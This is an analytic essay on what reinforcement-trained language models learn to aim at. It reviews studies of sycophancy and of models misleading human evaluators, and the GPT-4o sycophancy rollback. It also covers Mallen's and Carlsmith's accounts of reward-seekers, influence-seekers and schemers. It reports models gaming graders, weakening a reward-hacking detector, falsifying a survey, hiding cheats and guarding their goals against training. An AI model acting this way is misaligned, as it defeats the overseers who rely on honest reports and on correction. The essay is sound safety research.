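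Hubinger uses the same three characters in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, where the sycophant makes the business look successful to its owner. This corresponds to the rater's belief in the table. Cotra's sycophant is a broader category because it includes satisfying the letter of an instruction, which may not please anyone.

Cotra and Carlsmith also use "saint" differently. Cotra's saint wants what is good for the child, whereas Carlsmith's "training saint" would flatter if raters reliably rewarded flattery.

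Hubinger and Carlsmith disagreed about approval in comments on Carlsmith's report. Hubinger thinks a model's goals will nearly always be pointers to concepts it already has, and that a pointer to human approval is "the most plausible sycophant/reward-maximizer model". He compares a model with this pointer to Martin Luther, who on this account valued whatever the Bible told him to do, whereas Jesus valued what God values. Such a model would do whatever people approve of, and would change its behavior if they changed their minds.

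Hubinger is comparing sycophants with schemers, and he says that he isn't comparing either with the saint. So he is describing the most likely form of reward-seeker, not claiming that feedback training will usually produce one.

Carlsmith replies that a model can point at gold coins too, since they are also in its picture of the world. So even if a goal is a pointer, that doesn't favour approval over the thing approved of. He still takes the specified goal to be the helpfulness and honesty that raters approve of.

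Carlsmith and Hubinger are partly answering different questions, since Carlsmith asks what the training rewards and Hubinger asks what a model that seeks reward will have learned. But Carlsmith's answer works best in his own example, a nearly perfect process that rewards a model to the degree that it really is helpful and honest. If raters regularly prefer pleasant but wrong answers, "what raters approve of" becomes the simpler description of what is rewarded, just as "whatever the counter counts" was for the miscounted coins. How much this matters depends on how often raters make such mistakes and whether models learn to exploit them.

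### More approval, no more correct answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this with real people, using two tasks whose answers they could check. In the first, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The correct answer was the one that three to five readers had settled on without a time limit, so approval after full inspection stood in for the truth. In the second, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every benchmark test for the problem, 34 on average.

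They trained small models of about seven billion weights with three rewards. Two came from reward models for the question task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two chatbots' answers. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming. They had noticed that people check a program by writing two or three simple tests, so they gave a reward of 1 to programs that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests.

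They then asked 35 readers and 10 programming students to judge 250 outputs from before training and 250 from after it, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes for each output and the programmers had ten. Both groups were paid more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
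| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. After training, the models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing quotations. Their wrong programs had fewer helper functions and were harder to read, and they often passed all of the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% and was easier to recognize as wrong.

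The question task had serious problems, although the result looks like a clear case of training for approval at the expense of truth and researchers have often cited it as one. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that it cut each story off after 482 tokens (pieces of words), although the stories average about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough to settle the question. The reward model received none of the story. The trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98% of cases.

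They repeated the run with the Chatbot Arena reward, using a newer model that could read the whole story and reason before answering, and they showed the story to the reward model as well. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original run it had stayed at around 50%. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain with the other two rewards. The cuts also affected about a third of the programming problems, but in the version of their post on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the programming result.

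In a reply included in the same post, Wen's team says that truncation is common in widely used training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long texts. That seems a fair way to imitate hurried raters, but it's harder to defend cutting the story for the model that has to answer. The paper mentioned neither choice.

The question task supports a much weaker conclusion than the paper drew. A model that couldn't read the relevant part of the story had no way to be right, so its behaviour can't show that it preferred approval to correctness. The programming result is stronger evidence, but it is odd evidence that the model sought human approval, because that training used no human ratings. The model learned to pass two simple tests, and it fooled people because they also check programs with simple tests.

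### Thumbs-up as reward

In one case, ordinary users' clicks were part of the reward for training a widely used model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

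OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It calls this an early assessment and suspects that other parts of the update, such as how the model used its memory of past conversations, also contributed to the problem. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

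The checks before release failed. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead because of the users' reactions. Those users clicked in the model's favour and probably believed it was good, but the verdict after fuller inspection was unfavourable.

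None of this shows what the model was aiming at. Giving users' clicks more weight should make agreeable answers more common even in a model that has no concept of a user's approval. OpenAI also reduced much of the harm on the Sunday night by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before every conversation. New instructions might reduce flattery that was only a habit, but they might also reduce it in a model that sought approval, if the model took them as evidence of what people want.

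### Where agreeing comes from

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear, and researchers mostly measure it as agreement with a user's false claim. If raters like being agreed with, training on their feedback should produce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues, cited by Shapira and colleagues, found that people are more likely to prefer an answer that matches the user's beliefs, even after allowing for its truthfulness.

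To test whether reward models favour agreeing with the user, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of questions. The researchers then generated N answers to each question with an ordinary chat model and kept the highest-scoring one. As N grew, agreement became more common on the questions where the reward model favoured it and less common on the rest.

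They offer two reasons why a rater might prefer agreement. The rater may find the agreeing answer kinder, or may share the user's mistake. The difference matters for the list of targets because the rater chooses the agreeing answer in both cases but believes it only in the second. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers.

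Newer measurements suggest that human preference for agreement is too weak to support this account. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) distinguish deserved from undeserved agreement, since a model that confirms a true claim isn't being sycophantic. In three large collections of human preferences, they found that people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in a collection from Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on raters in five countries. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable, and the preference for agreement was often largest when the user was right.

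Whether raters prefer agreeable answers depends on who they are and what they are asked to do. When the user made an invalid moral claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. "Human approval" is therefore more than one target, and a model seeking the approval of Chatbot Arena voters would have to behave differently from one seeking the approval of Community Alignment's raters.

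Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model with another language model as judge. They chose twenty values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, such as empathy and social harmony, and gave the judge scoring instructions that either emphasised or played down one of them. After 1,000 training steps, undeserved agreement was 2.95 points higher when the instructions emphasised these values than when they played them down. Randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

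Some sycophancy exists before a model is trained on feedback. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from base models trained only to predict text to finished assistants. They put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how much it changed the model's probabilities. Every base model shifted towards the suggested answer, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger described as usually wrong. Later training left this order almost unchanged.

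The results were different for giving in during a conversation. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, and every later version dropped them more often. The increase began at supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers without any rater comparing them. The Tülu 3 models gave in most after this stage and less after preference training, while preference training made the OLMo 2 models give in more. These models had seven or eight billion weights and answered with a single letter, so larger models that reason at length may behave differently.

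*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that every model it tested gave people more reasons for their view than against it. The first few models released were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but the rise since 2024 is small and could be chance (p = 0.136).

All the models tested were sycophantic, but human preferences for sycophancy are mostly weak, and some of the sycophancy comes from earlier training. Amplification can partly explain how weak preferences lead to so much sycophancy, as it did when a 57% preference for the flawed calendar led the model to produce it 95% of the time. A model's agreement with its user still doesn't show that it is seeking the user's approval.

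### A habit of agreeing or an aim of being approved of

Feedback training selects, by construction, answers that people approve of, and the experiments confirm that this selection has an effect. A model could win approval through a habit that contains nothing about raters, such as going along with whatever view the user has. It could also work out what would please this person and say that. When a user makes an ordinary false claim, both approaches produce the same answer.

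A model that changes its answer when asked to reconsider might be trying to be right rather than to win approval. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models have learned to treat such a request as evidence that their first answer was wrong, and adds that genuine error correction and sycophantic giving in look the same from the outside.

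Yao and colleagues' data count against this last explanation for some models. Someone who treats an objection as evidence should give up a shaky answer more readily than a firm one. When the user's reply named a different answer, OLMo 2's later versions always abandoned even their firmest answers, and two other model families did so nearly as often. Qwen2.5's assistant dropped almost all of its shakiest answers but only about a quarter of its firmest. This is a good test of whether a model is weighing evidence, but it can't distinguish a model that gives in out of habit from one that aims for approval, since both would ignore the evidence.

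Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised undeserved agreement by 6.97 points. Including a past conversation with a different person raised it too. The first result is a small hint that models tailor their answers to please a particular person. But an agent that wants this user's approval has little use for someone else's conversation, unless it mistakes it for the user's own, so the two results together fit a loose habit of going along with people at least as well.

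A better test would change only what the model believes about its raters, using training documents as Højmark and colleagues do for graders. The documents could describe raters who look up every claim and mark down answers that leave an error uncorrected. A model that agrees out of habit should then keep agreeing, while one that aims at approval should start correcting people.

To tell whether a model aims at approval or at good answers, researchers need a different situation, where the model demonstrably knows the right answer but the rater would prefer a wrong one and can't detect the error. A saint in Cotra's sense would give the right answer and accept the lower rating. In Wen and colleagues' question task, the raters couldn't detect the error, but the model didn't know the right answer.

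### Answers that a program checks

Much recent training avoids raters by using tasks that a program can mark, such as code with tests or mathematics with a known answer. Shapira and colleagues point out that a bias means something different in the two settings. A reward model that favours agreement may be accurately reproducing its raters' preferences, whereas a unit test that passes a wrong program is badly written.

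As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for correctness itself. Correctness rose, and the models misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. Human approval is a poorer candidate for the target of a model trained mainly in this way, because nobody reads most of its answers. Pleasing a reader earns no reward, and a model that cared only about being liked would have no motive to get the code right. The model could still be seeking whatever the grader accepts, since the grader can be a test or a person.

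Automatic checking also doesn't guarantee that the agent aims at a good answer. The two-test reward in Wen and colleagues' programming task was automatic, and it taught a model to write programs that passed simple tests and failed the rest. The gap between looking right and being right depends on how much the check covers, whether it is done by a person or a program. Ten calendar tests that don't include the year 2100 will pass the same faulty repair that a hurried reader would approve.

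## Reinforcement and selection instead of reward

A score changes a model only through the update that follows, and a positive score doesn't always reinforce the behavior that earned it. The calendar program that crashed on some years earned 0.7, but training still made it rarer. If a model can learn to aim at whatever its grader accepts, it might also learn to aim at later steps, such as reinforcement itself or survival into the version the company releases.

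In January 2026, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research argued that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should find agents with these later aims plausible too. The usual case for reward-seeking is that wanting reward is a single aim that helps on every training task, and that an agent that wants it for its own sake doesn't have to reason about what reward is good for. Both points hold just as well for an agent that wants reinforcement, or that wants the company to deploy it. Mallen calls the whole family fitness-seekers. He doesn't claim that training will produce them.

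### From reward to influence

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, also by Mallen, supports this by describing a chain of causes and effects. A coding agent's work earns reward, the reward leads to an update, and the update gives whatever produced the work more influence over the deployed model. That influence has further effects. An agent could want any link in this chain for its own sake.

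| Link, earliest first | In the calendar example | Agent that wants it for its own sake |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A calendar that works | An agent that does its job |
| Reward on the episode | The total of 1.3 | Reward-seeker |
| Return on the action | The reward that comes after one particular action | Return-on-the-action seeker |
| Influence on the deployed model | The tendencies behind this repair survive into the release | Influence-seeker |
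| Long-term effects of that influence | Whatever the released model brings about over the years | Schemer |

The three middle rows describe fitness-seekers. In this chain, reward "screens off" the outcome, meaning that once we know the reward, knowing which tests passed doesn't help us predict how the update will change the model. Return comes later in the chain and screens off reward in the same way. An agent that competently pursued return should therefore do at least as well in training as one that pursued reward, and better wherever the two differ.

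Mallen also describes some related agents that don't fit on the chain. One cares about patterns of activity inside its own network that training has tied to success, much as happiness is tied to success in people. It would behave like the other fitness-seekers most of the time, but would choose to enter a machine that gave it those patterns directly.

### The return on a single action

In the simplest policy-gradient methods, training reinforces an action in proportion to its return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards from that point on:

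Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Suppose an episode has three actions, followed by rewards of 1, 0 and 5, and γ is 0.9. The first action's return is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05, the second's is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the third's is 5.

The early reward of 1 counts only towards the first action's return. Changing it to 100 would not change the returns on the second and third actions. An agent that chooses each action for that action's own return ignores reward it has already earned, while an agent that wants a high total for the episode counts it.

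That difference doesn't affect behaviour if the agent can't change what it has already earned, and in most language model training the two quantities are equal. The calendar agent receives one undiscounted score at the end, so reading the file, writing the rule and running the checks each have a return of 1.3, the same as the reward on the episode. Mallen concludes that if all of training looks like this, the two aims are equally fit and either might emerge.

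Discounting alone doesn't create a conflict between the actions either. With γ = 0.9, the return on the first action is r₁ + 0.9 × G₂, where G₂ is the return on the second, so raising G₂ also raises the return on the first. The agent at step one has no reason to want a different choice at step two.

The aims differ when training scores different actions by different standards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the group-comparison method GRPO, includes a version in which a reward model scores every step of a mathematical solution. Each token is credited with the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. If three steps have normalised scores of +1.0, −0.5 and +0.8, tokens in the first step get +1.3, tokens in the second get +0.3 and tokens in the third get +0.8. The second step's tokens get positive credit only because of the third step's score.

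There is still no conflict in that example, because later steps can't change earlier scores. A conflict arises only if an action affects a score that isn't counted in its own return. Mallen's example is Myopic Oversight with Non-myopic Approval, a method that adds an overseer's approval of each action only to that action's return. Suppose the calendar agent writes a plan and then edits the code, and the final score will be 1.3 either way. The overseer gives a showy plan 0.5 and a careful plan 0.3, but the showy plan leads to a messy edit that earns no approval, while the careful plan leads to an edit that earns 0.4. The return on the plan is then 1.8 if it is showy and 1.6 if it is careful, but the total of the approvals and the final score is 1.8 with the showy plan and 2.0 with the careful one. An agent that wants the highest return on each action writes the showy plan, and one that wants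 the highest total writes the careful plan.

Mallen calls actions "terminal allies" if they work unconditionally towards the same thing. All of a reward-seeker's actions in an episode are allies, while each action of a return-on-the-action seeker is allied only with itself. He thinks the approval method would favour return-on-the-action seekers over ordinary reward-seekers, but that it might just as well produce a patchwork of other drives.

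### Reward without matching reinforcement

*DeepSeekMath* separates the reward function, which supplies the score, from the algorithm, which turns the score into a "penalty or reinforcement". Different algorithms can use the same score very differently. One that the paper compares with GRPO reinforces every correct answer equally and does nothing to wrong ones. GRPO also makes wrong answers less likely, by an amount that depends on how the other answers sampled for the same question scored.

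Standard GRPO also divides the advantage by σ, the standard deviation of the group's scores. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the effect when scores are pass-or-fail. In the table, one attempt always scores 1, and only the scores of the other attempts in its group change. The last column shows a variant of GRPO without this division.

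| Scores in the group | Average | σ | Push on an attempt that scored 1 | Push without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | +0.75 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reward-seeker has no preference between these rows, because it scored 1 in each. An agent that wanted reinforcement would most like to be the only one in its group to succeed, and would get no reinforcement if everyone did. Tied groups are about as common in mathematics as on hard coding tasks. Using the recorded solve rates of 215,608 maths problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would all fail or all succeed.

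An agent normally can't see how the other attempts in its group scored, so it can't pick its group. It could still learn where reinforcement tends to be large. With pass-or-fail scores and large groups, dividing by σ changes the training objective on each problem from the success rate p to 2 arcsin √p, a result that Bay and Yearick take from earlier work. Raising p from 50% to 51% adds 0.020 to this objective, and raising it from 5% to 6% adds 0.044. Both changes raise average reward equally, but the improvement on the hard problem counts more than twice as much in training.

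Subtracting the average also makes the pushes on a group of attempts add up to zero. If the same motive drove all four attempts equally, the group would neither strengthen nor weaken that motive, however high the scores. A motive grows stronger only when the attempts it drives score higher than attempts it doesn't drive.

### A tournament between attempts

This suggests another kind of reward-seeker, which Mallen calls the zero-sum reward-seeker. It wants its reward to be high relative to the rewards of other attempts at the same task. If one attempt could lower the scores of the others in its group, GRPO would reinforce it for doing so.

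This matters little for an ordinary score, since one calendar repair has no effect on how the tests treat another. But developers sometimes want a model to give varied responses, and then the reward for each response depends on the rest of its group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that the expected update in such cases follows the response's effect on its own reward, plus α times its effect on the rewards of the others, where α = −1/(K − 1) and K is the size of the group. A designer who wanted the whole group to score well would need α = +1. With two responses, α is −1, so a response is reinforced equally for lowering the other's reward and for raising its own. With eight, α is −1/7, and it approaches zero in large groups.

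In one example, a response's reward is its quality multiplied by 1 + 2d, where d is its distance from the other response. Two different answers of quality 0.8 have d = 1 and get a reward of 2.4 each, while two copies of the same answer have d = 0 and get 0.8 each. GRPO subtracts the pair's average reward from each response's reward, which leaves zero in both cases, so tripling the reward doesn't change the reinforcement.

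Gao and colleagues tested this on a model with nine billion weights. They trained it on survey questions from many countries, with two samples per question, and rewarded it for reproducing the spread of human answers. With GRPO, the model settled on the majority answer, as they had predicted, and its squared error against the human answers rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. A corrected method, which credits each response with its effect on the whole group, reduced the error to 0.08.

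This clearly shows that training can favour something other than the reward the designers specified. The model only had to drift towards the most common answer, which it could do without knowing it belonged to a group, so the result is not evidence that it wanted to beat anyone.

### Clipping

Reward and reinforcement can also differ when rewards are very high. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, a method that uses each batch of attempts for several updates while limiting how much the policy changes. PPO divides an action's probability under the updated policy by its probability under the old one. Once this ratio leaves a set range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further out no longer improves the objective.

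Suppose an action has a probability of 10% and an advantage of +1. The objective increases as the probability rises to 12%, then stays flat. It would also level off at 12% if the advantage were +10. So beyond a certain point, more reward does not produce more reinforcement in that round of training.

A reward-seeker that ignored clipping would take risks that lower its reinforcement. Suppose it can choose between a safe repair with an advantage of +2 and a gamble with a one in ten chance of +50 and otherwise −2. The gamble is worth 3.2 on average, so a reward-seeker takes it. Suppose also, for simplicity, that clipping makes any advantage above +5 count as +5. The gamble's average reinforcement is then 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3, so training would gradually favour a model that chose the repair. Mallen thinks this could select for an agent that aims at its own influence on the model, but he finds it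 just as plausible that the agent would still want return and care less about very large amounts of it.

He slightly overstates the effect of clipping when he writes that it prevents probabilities from changing by more than a certain amount. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping limits the incentive to change the ratio of new to old probabilities, not the ratio itself, so other examples can still push a probability past the limit. Clipping also has no effect on the first update from a batch, when the old and new policies are still identical. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, as did Gao and colleagues in their main experiments. How far reward and reinforcement separate at the top therefore depends on settings that vary between companies and that a model would have trouble finding out.

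### Influence-seekers

An influence-seeker tries to keep shaping what the model does, and will give up reward if that helps. It can be just part of the model. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies the idea to a "cognitive pattern", a computation inside the network that affects its actions, and a network can contain many of them. A pattern's influence is the degree to which it is responsible for the model's actions. Researchers could in principle estimate it by removing the pattern, perhaps by setting some weights to zero, and measuring how much the probabilities of those actions change.

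Such a pattern could be fitter than a reward-seeking one because reward isn't the only thing that decides which patterns survive. After rewarding a model in training, a company also tests it on tasks kept out of training, reads its transcripts, tries it out and sometimes trains it again. OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update is an example of this later selection.

What Mallen calls an honest test would distinguish a reward-seeker from an influence-seeker. Developers put the model in an isolated environment and truthfully tell it that it controls its own weights and training there. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if it expects the developers to train that tendency away afterwards, because it cares only about the current episode. An influence-seeker should decline, because it would lose its place in the released model if it took the reward. Earlier in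 training, both motives would have led to the same choices, because high reward and survival came together. Mallen suggests that a model meeting such a test for the first time might quite naturally find that it had wanted survival.

A schemer would also decline, but for a different reason. It wants some further result, such as a particular state of the world decades from now, and values influence only as a means to it. If it found a better route to that result, it might accept losing its place in the deployed model. An influence-seeker has no further goal and cares only about the period of selection, perhaps the current training step or the life of one release. Mallen also thinks a schemer could become an influence-seeker during training if its reasoning about the distant goal went unused and faded.

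Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* contrasts fitness-seekers more broadly with "classic schemers". A classic schemer has one goal across all its copies and needs control of the world's resources to achieve it. Fitness-seekers mostly don't share a goal, since each copy of a reward-seeker cares about its own reward, and many of them could be satisfied with little. The essay acknowledges that this contrast is weakest for an agent that wants to do the work in deployment. Such an agent might want the most important work, which would be a large concession, and it has a reason to cover for other copies because the company could withdraw them all at once.

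"Influence on the deployed model" is also ambiguous if a company keeps updating the weights after release, because there is no single deployed model. The agent must want influence at some particular time, since a pattern that has influence today may lose it in next week's update.

### Tokens, habits and ideal types

Mallen replies that an agent can seek return without explicitly reasoning about it, so these agents need not do anything as absurd as calculating their standard deviations. They can rely mostly on habits, as long as they behave as though they wanted return, including in new situations.

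That answer is reasonable, but it makes the claim less precise. Training by return will make almost any policy behave as though it were seeking return on the tasks it has practised. *The behavioral selection model* concedes that its definition of a motivation can describe any behaviour, because a model that always closes its brackets counts as seeking closed brackets. Mallen regards this as useful, since the framework can then cover both goals and habits. But calling a model a return-seeker is informative only if the label predicts what the model does in new situations.

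The "action" in language model training is commonly a single token, and Mallen concedes that limits on computation make return-on-the-action seeking somewhat less plausible in that case. A plan to edit a file takes hundreds of tokens. If the model chose each token only for that token's own return, later tokens would depend on reasoning already done in earlier ones. This works when there is a single score at the end, because every token has the same return, but then the agent is indistinguishable from a reward-seeker. Where the returns differ, the model would have to work out which next token would get the highest return in one pass through its network. The idea is more convincing when an action is a whole message or a command, as in the example of the plan and the edit.

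Turner's comparison with evolution is also evidence against agents seeking the later links in the chain, because people want food, friends and children, which come much earlier in the causal order than genetic fitness. Language models' training data does include text about selection, but it includes far more about tests, marks and pleasing the boss, so models are more likely to come to seek those than an advantage estimate.

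Mallen calls his types idealised extremes with blurred boundaries, and expects real models to mix them with other motives. He supports his case with argument and reports no experiment in which a model gave up reward for reinforcement or survival. He also doubts that any of these aims would last once a model reflected on them, because "reward", "return" and "influence" fit many situations badly. For example, when someone asks a released model for a recipe, no grader will score the answer and no update will follow, so wanting return on its actions gives the model little guidance about what to do.

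## Whose reward and when: this episode, later episodes, hypothetical grading

A released model that answers a request for a recipe will probably never get a score for the answer. If it wants reward, it might still want a high score in a later training run, for another copy of itself, or from a judge it only imagines. Defining "reward" as a verdict rather than a stored number doesn't determine which of these it wants, because the definition doesn't specify whose reward or when.

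Whose reward an agent wants can affect how it does ordinary work. Suppose the agent that repaired the calendar works out what the hidden tests check, and could leave a note about them in a shared folder where later attempts will find it. Writing the note takes time and slightly lowers the agent's own score. An agent that wants reward only for this attempt skips the note, but one that wants reward for every copy of the model writes it.

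### Two meanings of "episode"

People usually describe the narrower agent as wanting reward "on the episode", but Carlsmith points out that "episode" has two meanings. The intuitive episode is any natural-seeming stretch of time that developers decide to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, usually because they give a reward at the end of it. The incentivized episode is the stretch of time after an action over which training directly pressures the model to care about consequences. If training ran from 1 January to 1 July 2023, the incentivized episode could have been much shorter than six months but no longer, because no update could have responded to anything that happened after training ended.

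An episode is often a single transcript, especially when the environment resets after each reward and nothing the model does can affect the next attempt. But Redwood Research notes that one reward might depend on work from several transcripts, in which case the episode includes all of them.

Carlsmith's test case is a game in which each day's agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. An agent that always gives earns about 10 points a day in the long run, and one that always takes earns 1. If the developers called each day an episode but training taught the agent to give, the incentivized episode would be longer than a day.

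Krueger and colleagues ran this kind of test with simple agents in 2020, and plain policy-gradient methods learned to take because yesterday's choice is already settled. If yesterday's agent gave, today's agent gets 10 points by giving and 11 by taking. If yesterday's agent took, today's agent gets 0 by giving and 1 by taking. Taking always earns one more point that day, and the update credits today's action only with today's points.

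Carlsmith is still a little unsure about this, because a day that follows a gift brings more points than the agent expected, which might reinforce whatever it did that day. The worry disappears if giving and taking are equally likely to fall on such days. Suppose half the days follow a gift and the agent gives half the time, so the average reward is 5.5. Giving then has an advantage of +4.5 on days that follow a gift and −5.5 on other days, which averages to −0.5, while taking averages +0.5.

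However, if the agent tends to give several days in a row, giving gets credit for reward that came from the previous day's gift. Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action brings, can make this mistake. Suppose 90% of the agent's gifts fall on lucky days but only 20% of its takings do. Giving then appears to be worth 9 points and taking only 3. Carlsmith reprints results from Krueger and colleagues for five Q-learning agents. Three learned to take, but two learned to give almost 90% of the time, although the algorithm ignored rewards from later days.

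Selection on top of the updates can also lengthen the incentivized episode. Carlsmith imagines developers who train 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each, then keep the agent that does best in the last game. This selection would favour an agent that could sacrifice early games to play the last one better. In many cases, he expects such selection to be much weaker than the updates.

An agent can want things beyond the incentivized episode, even though training directly rewards only what happens within it. An agent trained to collect gold coins for ten minutes might learn to want coins in those ten minutes, or coins over all time, and both goals could earn the same reward. Evolution has been running for only a few billion years, so it cannot have selected people for the effects of their actions a trillion years from now, yet some people care about those effects. Similarly, an agent trained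 on episode reward may or may not want reward over all time. Training doesn't directly push it to care about the longer period, but it may not push it to stop caring either.

The definition has awkward cases. A company might reward a model immediately for decisions that look likely to increase profits years later, and if its overseers are good judges, the highest-scoring model may be one that really wants long-term profit. Carlsmith still calls that goal beyond-episode, because the updates respond to predicted profits, not actual ones. A commenter on his report thinks the whole concept is confused and that, as a result, some of the report's conclusions about the likelihood of beyond-episode goals don't hold.

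### This conversation, these weights, every model of that name

An on-episode reward-seeker wants reward only for the current episode, while a beyond-episode reward-seeker wants it for a larger group of episodes. Which kind a model becomes may depend on whether it takes "my reward" to mean the reward for this conversation, for everything the same weights do, or for every model with the same name.

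There is some reason to expect a model to start with a broad idea of whose reward counts as its own. A language model's training text tends to describe an AI as a single character with one name, not as thousands of separate conversations. Companies also train models to have a consistent character. If most of this training happens before reinforcement learning, a model that starts to think about its reward may already think of itself as the weights or the whole family of models.

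Researchers found slight evidence for this in a model they had deliberately trained to reward-hack. When they asked it to write instructions for a classifier that detects reward hacking, it reasoned about how to weaken the instructions, though nobody would apply the classifier to that episode. It might have been protecting the scores of other copies of itself. But because it was trained to cheat, it may simply have learned to work against anything that exposes cheating.

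Some evidence also points to a narrower meaning. In one transcript published by OpenAI, an o3 model under training pressure to falsify a survey reasons that "we only care about grade for this conversation". Claude Opus 4.6 has occasionally expressed concern about a conversation ending, which suggests it sometimes thinks of itself as that conversation.

Training penalises the broader meaning only when episodes affect one another. Suppose two copies work on separate parts of a program and the developers score each part separately. If one copy takes time to help the other, its own score falls by 0.2 and the other's rises by 0.5. The pair gains 0.3 in total, but the helper's update reflects only its own loss, so training makes helping rarer, as with the agents that give points away.

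Another example is confession training, where a model has to explain honestly in one episode what it did in an earlier one. A beyond-episode seeker might hide a successful cheat so that developers wouldn't fix the loophole, and get a low score for the dishonest confession. An on-episode seeker would confess, since the earlier reward no longer matters to it. A model might also leave clues for later attempts, like the note about the hidden tests, or try to change which tasks come next. Even when these efforts work, they take time away from its current task, and a monitor may catch some of them.

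But if every attempt runs in its own sealed container, the model cannot help other attempts or leave notes for them. The two kinds of reward-seeker then behave alike, and a broader aim can survive without the model doing anything to protect it.

Where the broader aim does reduce reward, training can narrow it, or the model can learn to guard it. Goal-guarding means doing what training rewards so that updates don't change the goal. For example, a beyond-episode seeker could confess today to avoid an update that would make it care less about other copies' rewards, giving up some reward now to get more later.

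Narrowing a beyond-episode seeker's aim to the current episode may be easy, since both kinds of agent want reward and differ only in which episodes count. Beyond-episode seekers also face more temptation during training than an agent that wants to make paperclips. The paperclip agent can't make paperclips during a coding task, so it has little reason to misbehave there, but a beyond-episode seeker can help another copy immediately and lose reward by doing so. However, it already thinks about graders and oversight, which is much of what goal-guarding requires. It also has a reason to look good in the developers' checks before release, whereas an on-episode seeker doesn't care about later episodes.

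Redwood Research argues that an on-episode seeker wouldn't protect even its way of making decisions, because it doesn't care how it will act in later episodes. If it began to sacrifice its own reward to cooperate with copies in other episodes, training would remove the habit and the agent wouldn't resist. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports a related experiment. Causal decision theory judges an action only by what it causes, so the fact that an identical twin will probably make the same choice is no reason to cooperate. Before training, the model Kimi K2.6 never said in 20 attempts that cooperating with a twin was irrational, but afterwards it said so in 18 of 20. Training on such games can therefore change how a model talks about cooperating with its copies, but this is weaker evidence about whose reward the model wants, since an agent could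 accept the theory and still care about its twin's score.

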